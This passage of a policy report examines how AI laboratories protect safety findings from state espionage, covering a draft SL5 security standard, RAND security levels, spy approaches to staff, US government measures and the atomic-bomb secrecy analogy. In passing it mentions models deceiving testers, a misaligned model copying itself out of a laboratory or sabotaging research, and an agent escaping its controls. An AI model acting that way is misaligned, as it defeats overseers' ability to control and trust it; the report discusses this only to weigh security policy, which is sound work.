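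### What a draft standard for the top level adds

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) turns the highest level into more specific requirements. It is a first draft, published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

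The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connections. All the network's equipment is in "Red Zones", rooms with soundproofed walls, shielding against radio signals and, wherever safety codes permit, no windows. Staff enter through double doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind them. They can't bring in wireless devices, and the rooms contain no cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Only people with the highest of five staff grades can enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

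Within this network, "weight enclaves" hold the models themselves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues say this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave.

That condition is a serious weakness when the secret is a finding. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the laboratory sets the limit on outgoing data so that copying them would take a year. At that rate, about 32 kilobytes a second, the safeguard's code would get out in 50 seconds and the two-sentence fix in about a hundredth of a second. The draft includes research among the assets to protect and calls for other defences, such as monitoring for hidden messages. But its strongest mechanical barrier, which works for weights, does almost nothing to protect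 a short text.

The staff matter more for protecting findings. The draft requires every employee to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances, and to undergo new checks every 13 to 18 months. Those in more sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on other employment. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest private companies can feasibly come to government clearance, but they doubt it would be enough against a state. They also leave open whether a laboratory can credibly certify its own buildings, and whether privacy law in states such as California would allow the monitoring they propose.

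### What high security would do to safety research

At ISL4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights. A reviewer worried about leaks has much more reason to refuse permission than to grant it, so useful safety results could stay unpublished even if they posed little risk. Researchers would need approval for foreign travel, which would make it harder for them to learn at a conference that someone else had found a flaw in their method. They would also have to work from approved offices and could not use AI coding assistants that send data to outside companies.

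Compartments could also make it harder to understand a failure. To find out why a model deceived its testers, a researcher may need the test records, the training recipe and reports of earlier incidents. If each is in a separate compartment, she has to request summaries from people who don't know which details matter. A summary was enough for Chen because she had a precise question, but someone investigating an unexplained failure may not know what to ask for.

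The draft SL5 standard would particularly affect researchers who study a model's inner workings. They need its weights, so they would have to work inside a weight enclave, where the draft forbids interactive coding. Every program would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before running. Researchers who normally adjust an experiment within minutes of seeing the last result might have to wait for approval each time.

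ISL5 could exclude many researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose limiting some insights to people cleared by a single country and not routinely sharing them with foreign governments or foreign staff. Because laws prohibit excluding employees by nationality, a laboratory would probably need government involvement to apply such a rule, and it would lose some of its safety researchers if it did.

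These restrictions would apply only to the insights a laboratory chose to protect at this level, and it could exempt most of its safety work. Thiergart and colleagues observe that many defences against spies would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the laboratory or sabotage research. A company might therefore build weight enclaves for safety reasons and still publish most of its findings. The two RAND scales allow this, since a laboratory can choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

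### The evidence behind the levels

The levels rest mainly on expert judgement. For the report on weights, RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers generally included a method of attack only if they found evidence of its use or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely. The scores for how easily each grade of attacker could carry out a method are less certain, because they are rounded averages and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

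The 2026 report drew on a smaller group of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Several specialised in security engineering, security leadership or espionage, but only one had expertise in AI safety and one in AI research. They judged which attacks were feasible and which measures would help, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. The report's list of tables doesn't include one for the scores, so readers can't see how close the judgements were.

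Nobody tested the levels by trying to break into a laboratory that met them. This matters most for ISL5, because few outsiders know what a state's best-funded operations can do. The attacker grades also describe human teams. If AI agents can do much of the work, ten criminals may soon do what once took 100 people, and a level that is strong enough against today's attackers could become too weak.

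The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and about the importance of compartments and staff vetting. They disagreed more about measures needed only against states. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential. The two sides largely agreed that the measures most disruptive to research would improve security and be costly, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them.

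Some safety findings also fall outside the report's subject, algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as things that materially improve an AI system's performance, efficiency or similar qualities. RLHF clearly qualifies, and so does the two-sentence fix. A test result showing that a model can help with a cyberattack doesn't improve any system, and neither does an account of how an agent escaped its controls. The same locks and confidentiality rules would protect these documents, but the report offers little basis for estimating how much a state would spend to get them. A state might pay a great deal for an incident report describing an unrepaired flaw, but almost nothing for the same report a month after the repair.

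## How well the laboratories are protected now

A laboratory needs at least ISL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels of protection for insights, to keep a safety finding from a leading intelligence service. Laboratories don't announce which level they have reached, and they have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since attackers would read the description too. Outsiders have to rely on the laboratories' policies, estimates by people who have dealt with these companies, and press reports about spies approaching their employees. Most of this evidence suggests that the laboratories are below ISL4, but much of it is old or second-hand, and some of it concerns only model weights.

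### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, calls for stronger safeguards and security for models that could do more harm. Anthropic groups these precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's levels despite the similar numbering.

The October 2024 version of the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, including activists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and some state-sponsored programmes. It did not require this protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a state.

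On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened that exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state (Anthropic 2026), calling the change a minor revision. That month it also released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). RAND counts any employee who steals secrets as an OC3 attacker, so a company that excludes the more sophisticated ones promises slightly less than third-level protection.

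The exception matters more for findings than for weights, because a researcher recruited by a state could memorize a short finding and pass it on.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but in its public list of changes it doesn't say whether the new version keeps the exception for insiders. The company no longer suggests that it could resist states on its own. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, Anthropic cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security agencies. It replaced some firm commitments with public goals, including ambitious research projects on information security. It had launched the planned projects by April, but they won't stop attackers until they produce results.

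The ASL-3 standard is about weights, but some measures in the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 would protect findings too. The company intended to give employees different levels of clearance, restrict who could see its training techniques and monitor access to its most valuable intellectual property. It also planned to search its offices regularly for hidden surveillance devices and to encourage staff to report suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place, but it described the plans as non-binding and left out sensitive details.

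These restrictions resemble the compartments at ISL3. They mention training techniques, so a method like RLHF would probably have been covered before its publication. It is less clear whether Anthropic would guard test results or incident analyses as closely, because many more people may need to read them. Managers use test results to decide whether to release a model, for example, and engineers throughout the company may need to learn from an incident.

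OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks. Such frameworks set out what a company intends to do, but outsiders can't tell from them how well the measures work. Testimony at Linwei Ding's trial described Google's controls more fully, but only as they were in 2022 and 2023, and Google may have improved them since.

### What outsiders estimate

In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing the second level of security and moving towards the third. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on the fourth, and that some laboratories were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since no laboratory states its level publicly.

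Thiergart was using RAND's security scale for model weights, and she called algorithmic secrets much harder to protect. She also said developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Under RAND's definitions, weights must stay on servers from level 2 upwards, so any laboratory that allowed this had not fully met level 2.

Her work with the laboratories makes her better informed than most outsiders. But her estimate was an impression, not the result of an inspection, and it is more than 18 months old. She also runs a project to raise security to the highest level, which may lead her to judge existing security harshly.

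A month before her talk, TIME described a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI and security. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who are brothers, spent a year on the research and visited a large technology company's data centre with former American special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. The brothers concluded that security at the laboratories had improved somewhat over the previous year but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

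The Harrises also said they had learned of a theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. They heard about it while talking to national security officials and data-centre operators. TIME's account doesn't identify the company, the attacker or the stolen material. Without those details nobody can check the story, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that the attacker took a safety finding.

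In the report, a former OpenAI researcher also claimed that two weaknesses would let a state steal the company's weights. Someone had reported one of them on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the company left it unrepaired for months. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated and that a committee of its board oversaw a "rigorous security program". It did not say which attackers it expects to stop. TIME saw only a redacted version of the report, which left out the details of both weaknesses.

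Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave TIME a simpler reason for doubt. Criminal gangs had already reached the chip company Nvidia's intellectual property, and China's intelligence services are far more capable. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a spring 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, adds that some experts think today's commercial security products can't protect any internet-connected system from a state. If they are right, even a well-run company would have to disconnect its most sensitive work from the internet, as ISL4 requires, to keep a state out.

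The outside assessments agree with one another and with Anthropic's own view of states. But they all rest on work done in 2025 or earlier, and people in the small field of AI security talk to each other, so the assessments' agreement is weaker evidence than several independent inspections would be.

### Spies in gyms and playgrounds

By 2026 the laboratories were warning their employees about spies who might approach them in person. In October, The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's training in an article that Mint republished. In one training scenario, a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee who is also there with a child, and begins to ask about work. It is unclear from the article whether this has happened to anyone.

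OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards clean in case a spy has recruited the cleaning or kitchen staff. It warns them about people who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce them. Employees of Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2 December 2026), summarised in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, describes a suspected approach to an engineer from Google's AI division. Earlier in the year, a woman approached him in a New York gym. She said she came from a Californian town near the one where he grew up, and that she shared his love of climbing. He turned down her invitation to dinner, but met her again the next day near his hotel. He reported the coincidences to Google's security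 team, which later told him that she was very probably a spy.

A member of that team told the newspaper that suspected cases of this kind had almost doubled in a year, and that many of the targets worked in AI. Some companies had discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. The increase may partly reflect the warnings, since employees who have heard about such approaches are more likely to notice and report them.

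A government figure shows much slower growth. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, about 7% more than the year before, according to Key4biz. But this figure covers companies and universities with security clearances, so it is weak evidence about the laboratories.

People who work in corporate security suspect that the known cases are a small part of the total. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He has a commercial interest in the subject and gave no evidence for the number. Former FBI officials say in *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) that technology companies and officials have sometimes played down or suppressed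 suspected espionage investigations for fear of hurting business.

The warnings address the easiest way for a short finding to leak. The Google engineer's case shows that they can work, if he did meet a spy. But they depend on each employee's judgement, and an employee who has said too much may be too embarrassed to report it.

### Jacob Coxon's 90% estimate

In the autumn of 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on Patrick Bet-David's podcast that China already had spies inside both companies. Bet-David asked how sure he was, and Coxon said 90%, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

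Coxon had left Anthropic in September, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. He believes the laboratories have spies in them because they hired people from around the world quickly and with little vetting, whereas defence contractors have to check backgrounds and restrict the employment of foreigners. He also thinks China can hack the companies whenever it wants. As a former employee, he can describe how the companies vetted him and what he could see there. But he worked on the early stages of training models, not on security, and he gave no example of a spy or a theft.

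Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Antena 3. His objection is reasonable because many researchers at American laboratories come from China, and a confident public claim without evidence encourages colleagues to suspect them. But it doesn't show that Coxon is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much his estimate depends on an unknown number. Suppose the two companies have 5,000 employees between them and each employee independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for Chinese intelligence. The chance that at least one does is

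$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{5000} \approx 92\%.$$

If each employee's chance is 1 in 20,000, the result is only about 22%. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a reliable figure to put into the formula, so the 90% is best read as Coxon's opinion.

Even if he is right, his conclusion that China could steal the laboratories' advances at any moment doesn't follow. In the first example, the company would have two or three spies on average. One might work in sales and another on a team that never sees the finding China wants. How much they could take would depend on how well the company had limited each employee's access to its secrets.

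### Help from the American government

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11. It gave several departments and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their most advanced technology. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists what the partnerships may include:

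- sharing intelligence about threats
- staging joint attacks to test defences
- helping to vet employees
- doing security research that companies can't undertake alone
- strengthening the security of data centres

This list addresses real weaknesses. A company can call a job applicant's former employer, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name. The government can, and it can also warn a laboratory about an operation it has detected elsewhere. The Cipher Brief had called for much of this a year earlier.

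But the memorandum doesn't require any company to take part or to meet a minimum standard, and the work depends on Congress funding it. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this applies to AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Losing a contract would not automatically disqualify a company from security help, and the memorandum allows temporary exceptions for sharing threat intelligence. Still, a laboratory in a dispute with the government may hesitate to let officials vet its staff.

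The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its functions include coordinating investigations, recommending which cases to prioritise and advising on legislation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have seats on it, ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports. Better coordination might lead to more convictions and deter people like Ding, who would have to fear prison, but it would do less to deter an intelligence officer working from Beijing.

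The Trump administration has dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, according to Key4biz's summary of New York Times findings. The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the strike force under President Biden to combat the theft of strategic technology and breaches of export controls. It had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House responded that counterintelligence arrests had risen by 42% in 2025, but didn't answer questions about the strike force.

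The FBI may also have fewer people looking for spies. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts even as foreign espionage threats soar* (October 2026) cites five anonymous people who said that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their positions. They said field offices had moved agents and analysts, without an order from the director, to violent crime and immigration, which the bureau's leaders consider more important. The loss of analysts had made it harder to open new investigations, they said.

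An FBI spokesperson told NPR "This is false" and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. That number includes staff from other agencies and from state and local police, so the FBI's own squads could still be short of agents. The bureau has published no vacancy figures that would settle the question. Arrest totals don't settle it either, because counterintelligence officers often prefer to watch a spy network or have someone quietly expelled rather than make an arrest.

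A shortage of agents would matter most for thefts that the companies miss. Google learned about Ding's start-up from an outsider, and OpenAI's own staff found the recording device in its conference room. In both cases the FBI came in once the company had a suspect. To find a spy whom the company doesn't suspect, agents may have to begin with a foreign intelligence officer and follow that person's contacts for months, which takes many people. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

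### Vetting by nationality

Google and OpenAI have tightened their screening of new and existing staff because of fears of espionage, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Calcalist. Coxon wants to go further, with mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners, similar to the limits in the aerospace industry. Some Trump administration officials say that AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals is in itself a security weakness.

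A strict rule would deprive the laboratories of many researchers. People from China made up 38% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States, and Americans 37%, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3. Three years earlier the shares were 27% and 31%. The figures cover the whole country, so the share at any one laboratory may be quite different. Some of the researchers counted as coming from China may since have become American citizens.

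Thiergart wants the strictest security but argues that the laboratories don't have time to replace their foreign staff. She says that non-citizens fill many technical jobs, perhaps including critical ones, and that the American clearance process is too slow for the industry. She would design new checks and accept anyone who passes them and wants to work for the American side. She also thinks the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programmes would slow research too much for the companies to stay competitive.

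Excluding Chinese employees would mostly affect innocent people. If 1 in 500 of a company's Chinese employees worked for Beijing, the company would lose 499 honest employees for every spy it removed. Some of those 499 would be safety researchers. Some might join Chinese developers and take years of experience with them, so China would legally gain the knowledge the rule was supposed to protect.

Such a rule also would not stop everyone willing to sell secrets. A computer specialist who had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency pleaded guilty in August 2026 after the FBI arrested him for trying to pass classified information to a foreign power. The government had presumably vetted him far more thoroughly than a laboratory vets a researcher. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands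 of dollars for private information about the kingdom's critics.

Hiring checks also miss people who change later. An interview when Google hired Ding could hardly have revealed that he would start copying its files three years later. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider threats, told the Wall Street Journal that companies tend to verify who someone is and then trust what they do. Repeated checks and limits on access apply to every employee, regardless of nationality, and would have been more likely to catch Ding.

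### The distance to ISL4

ISL4 would restrict work on sensitive insights to approved offices and isolated systems, with searches at the exit. OpenAI advises its employees to use screen filters on public transport, which suggests that at least some of them work on confidential material there. Anthropic's plans from 2024 mention neither isolated research systems nor searches at the exit, though the company may have added them since or left them out of the public version.

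Thiergart estimated that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3 in May 2025. Even if each had gained a full level since then, most would only now be finishing level 3. Her estimate was for weights, which a laboratory may well guard more closely than its findings.

Actual protection could be better than it appears if a laboratory has secretly moved a few of its most valuable projects into much more secure conditions, or worse if some controls don't work in practice. For an ordinary safety finding, current protection is probably one or two levels below ISL4. That is a rough judgement based mostly on estimates about model weights, and confirming it would take an independent inspection or a realistic attempt to steal a finding.

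## What wartime secrecy about the atomic bomb did and did not keep

People on both sides of the dispute over AI secrecy cite the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 physicists in New York withheld a measurement from their German rivals, and Aschenbrenner, who argues for locking down AI laboratories, credits their silence with ruining the German bomb effort. A few years later spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union from one of the most closely guarded laboratories in the world.

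### Szilard's failed pact of 1939

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or undergo fission, when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each fission released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, possibly an explosive one. He wanted American, British and French physicists to keep such results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

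In March, Szilard's and Fermi's groups both detected the neutrons and agreed to delay their papers. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had made the same discovery and published it. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, the French doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed by a few refugees. They feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first, and they thought privately circulated copies would reach Germany anyway. Columbia then published too. One laboratory's independent discovery was enough to end the secrecy, much as DeepSeek's R1 paper made a reasoning method public regardless of what OpenAI did.

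### The graphite measurement

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split it than the fast ones that fission releases. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, works well but is scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, is easier to obtain but has to be very pure. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons roughly 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so a few boron atoms per million carbon atoms can double the graphite's absorption.

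Physicists measure this absorption in millibarns. In April 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson obtained 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon, which made a graphite reactor look feasible. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi "really lost his temper". But George Pegram, the head of the department, sided with Szilard, and Columbia did not publish it. (Aschenbrenner dates the quarrel to the autumn, but Szilard places it in the spring.)

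In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from the German company Siemens and obtained 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite and measured the ash to correct for impurities, which left 7.5 millibarns for the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a graphite reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns. With the result so close to that limit, Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable, and the German project concentrated on heavy water. Situational Awareness argues that Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake, and that the choice of heavy water "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

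### Whether the silence changed the outcome

Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, also blamed Bothe. He said in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had made Bothe's absorption values too high and that the others had believed them. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) tested this explanation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* by simulating the experiment. They found that even 1% air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, far above what Bothe measured.

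A later analysis found that Bothe's figure for the graphite's neutron absorption was only about 20% too high, because he had used an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi had used the same value. Boron in the graphite, about seven atoms per million, was a larger problem. Most of it had escaped when Bothe burned the graphite, so he attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon. Fermi's figure for carbon was nearly right, but almost certainly because of errors in his own experiment.

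| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Recalculated by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940); 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

Bothe would have had reason to suspect impurities if he had seen Fermi's figure. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron just three months after Bothe's experiment, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The German army distributed the project's reports on a need-to-know basis, so German secrecy may have delayed the correction more than American secrecy did.

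The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. The Americans solved the problem in 1942 with exceptionally pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, hotter furnaces and the highest priority in war production. Park and colleagues conclude that, regardless of what Bothe had measured, graphite was not a realistic option for wartime Germany.

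Heavy water also suited Germany better than Aschenbrenner's account suggests. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) points out that Germany had captured the world's only large heavy-water plant, in Norway, and that a heavy-water reactor would have been easier to fit into a bombproof cavern than a graphite one. German experiments with heavy water and American experiments with graphite both achieved a net gain in neutrons in mid-1942.

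Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, so there was none for secrecy to stop. They cite an estimate that Germany spent 10 million marks on all its nuclear work, while the United States spent $2 billion. The historian Mark Walker thinks that the German scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed. Popp and colleagues sharply dispute this, but both sides accept that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Walker argues that Germany saw little need for a new weapon while it seemed to be winning, and that from early 1942 the army needed results sooner than the research could deliver them.

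The strongest argument for secrecy is that these priorities depended partly on what the scientists reported. In the winter of 1941–42 the German army said it could justify the work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. A published American result might have made officials more optimistic and more willing to pay for purer graphite. Secrecy may therefore have denied Germany a useful clue, but the claim that it decided the outcome is weak.

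Germany's response to a more important finding, which the Americans did publish, is further evidence against that claim. In June 1940 the physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported that uranium turns into new elements when it absorbs neutrons. German scientists could infer from this that a reactor would produce bomb material, later named plutonium, which they could separate chemically. But Germany had almost none of the particle accelerators needed to study plutonium and never set up a programme to produce it.

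### What the spies took from Los Alamos

The United States designed its bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as part of the secret Manhattan Project. Guards controlled access to the site, censors read the mail, and the army compartmentalized information. Soviet intelligence was already well informed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets of Britain's 1941 decision to begin bomb research within days of it being made, and that the Soviets heard of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

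Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. In January 1950 he confessed to giving the Soviet Union top-secret information about the design of weapons developed there during and shortly after the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). He had spied for most of a decade. He came under suspicion only after American codebreakers deciphered a wartime Soviet message that named him, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*.

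Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he told the Soviets about implosion, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. Some of the plutonium in a bomb fissions spontaneously, which can set off the bomb too early and waste most of its force. Implosion avoids this by using explosives arranged around the plutonium to compress it extremely fast, and the detonators have to fire within about a millionth of a second of each other. Hall could have explained the principle in a minute, but Popp and colleagues consider making it work the hardest problem that Los Alamos solved.

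Restricting the secret to a small group did not stop a member of the group from passing it on. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. Fuchs "knew all about it", according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Aschenbrenner's plan to limit the details of each AI breakthrough to a few dozen people would have the same weakness.

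### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Dean thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years conservative. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that all the atomic spies together sped it up by about two years.

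These figures are informed guesses about what would have happened without the spies. American forecasts are a poor check on them. In 1946 US intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviets tested one in 1949, but the analysts may simply have underestimated Soviet scientists, so the gap doesn't show how much time the spies saved.

Those scientists objected when former intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s. They published secret records of their own work, according to History Today. They admitted that the stolen information had kept them off false trails, but said it had left them many questions to solve. Their account is more consistent with spying having saved the Soviets one or two years than with spies having simply handed over a bomb. The Soviets could learn from stolen documents which kind of plant to build, but they still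 had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

### The official history

The Soviets could get some of their information without stealing it. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Smyth Report described the laboratories, the production sites and the basic physics of the bomb. Smyth later wrote in an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency that the report's main purpose was to explain how greatly the bomb had changed world politics.

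General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to protect technical details but thought outsiders would soon learn the general picture from the newspapers. Critics replied that the general picture was more valuable, because anyone who knew which methods had worked could fill in the details. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which was sold in bookshops, disclosed the secret that Szilard had fought to keep. It stated that by June 1940 the Americans considered graphite and uranium the easiest route to a chain reaction, and it mentioned that spring's carbon measurements.

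The Soviets soon translated the Smyth Report and distributed it widely. Its effect is hard to separate from that of espionage, since the same scientists could use both sources. The report spared them the work of finding out which methods had succeeded, though they already knew from the destruction of Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

One sentence in the first edition, much like the analysis of an AI incident, described an unforeseen effect that had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, from working. Fission had produced substances that absorbed neutrons, a problem known as poisoning. American officials removed the sentence from the next edition, but the Russian translation included it word for word, so a Soviet engineer who read it would know to expect the problem. If officials had withheld the sentence from the start, the Soviets might have had a delay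 or an accident.

### An unsuspecting rival and an alerted one

The graphite figure stayed secret under favourable conditions. Few people knew it, Germany wasn't looking for it, and it was useful mainly to someone who already doubted Bothe's result. German intelligence apparently did not know how large the American project became, but the Soviet Union knew about the project and had informants inside it.

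Silence can alert a rival. In June 1940 Soviet physicists reported in an American journal that uranium occasionally undergoes fission on its own. The lack of any American response helped convince them that the United States had a big secret project. Similarly, if an AI laboratory suddenly stops publishing on a method it has regularly written about, its competitors may guess that the method has become important.

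AI laboratories today are more like Los Alamos than Columbia in 1940, because China clearly knows that they have something worth learning, whether or not it has an agent in any of them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's leadership had probably not yet grasped how powerful AI might become, which gave the laboratories time to improve their security. By the autumn of 2026 China and the United States were discussing AI at the highest level, American agencies were accusing Chinese companies of copying models, and the laboratories were training their staff to recognise spies.

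A rival can know that a laboratory matters without knowing about a particular finding, such as a flaw in the laboratory's monitoring software. Withholding that finding could then work as well as withholding the graphite figure did, as long as nobody is spying on the laboratory, but a spy who copies the safety team's files doesn't need to know in advance which finding is valuable.

### Where the comparison fails

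The Manhattan Project could rely on government powers that no AI company has, such as censoring letters and taking over a graphite manufacturer's production. Even before the government took control, nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of one journal editor, John Tate, who cooperated with Szilard's plan. AI researchers can put papers online without going through an editor. Los Alamos was closer to ISL5, RAND's highest security level, than any AI laboratory is known to be, and it still had at least two spies.

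AI researchers can also change employers freely, whereas Fermi could hardly have left Columbia to work for Heisenberg. Situational Awareness cites Aschenbrenner's friends as saying that the Chinese company ByteDance had offered senior jobs to almost everyone named on Google's paper on its Gemini model.

AI models also differ from the bomb in that rivals can test and distil commercial models, whereas the Soviet Union could not buy an American bomb and test it.

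A rival may be able to use a stolen AI finding much sooner than the Soviets could use stolen information about the bomb. The Manhattan Project hired more than 94,000 people just to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, and the Soviets needed factories of their own before they could turn Fuchs's information into a weapon. A leading Chinese developer already has chips and models it can use to try a new safety method. The four years between the American and Soviet bombs are therefore a poor guide to how long a laboratory would keep its lead after a leak.

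## Which safety findings are worth withholding, and whom secrecy shuts out

A rival state's spies may steal a finding that a laboratory withholds, while academics, other companies and regulators usually go without it. Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends on how likely the rival is to get the finding anyway, how much damage the rival could do with it, and how much everyone else loses by not having it.

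### Kokotajlo's argument

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would not hide the work from China, though it would hide it from nearly everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group, wrote the essay. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

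Kokotajlo guessed that laboratories usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the first company with AGI to try to hide it for longer while using it to build more powerful systems, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then have the job of finding out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each might leak.

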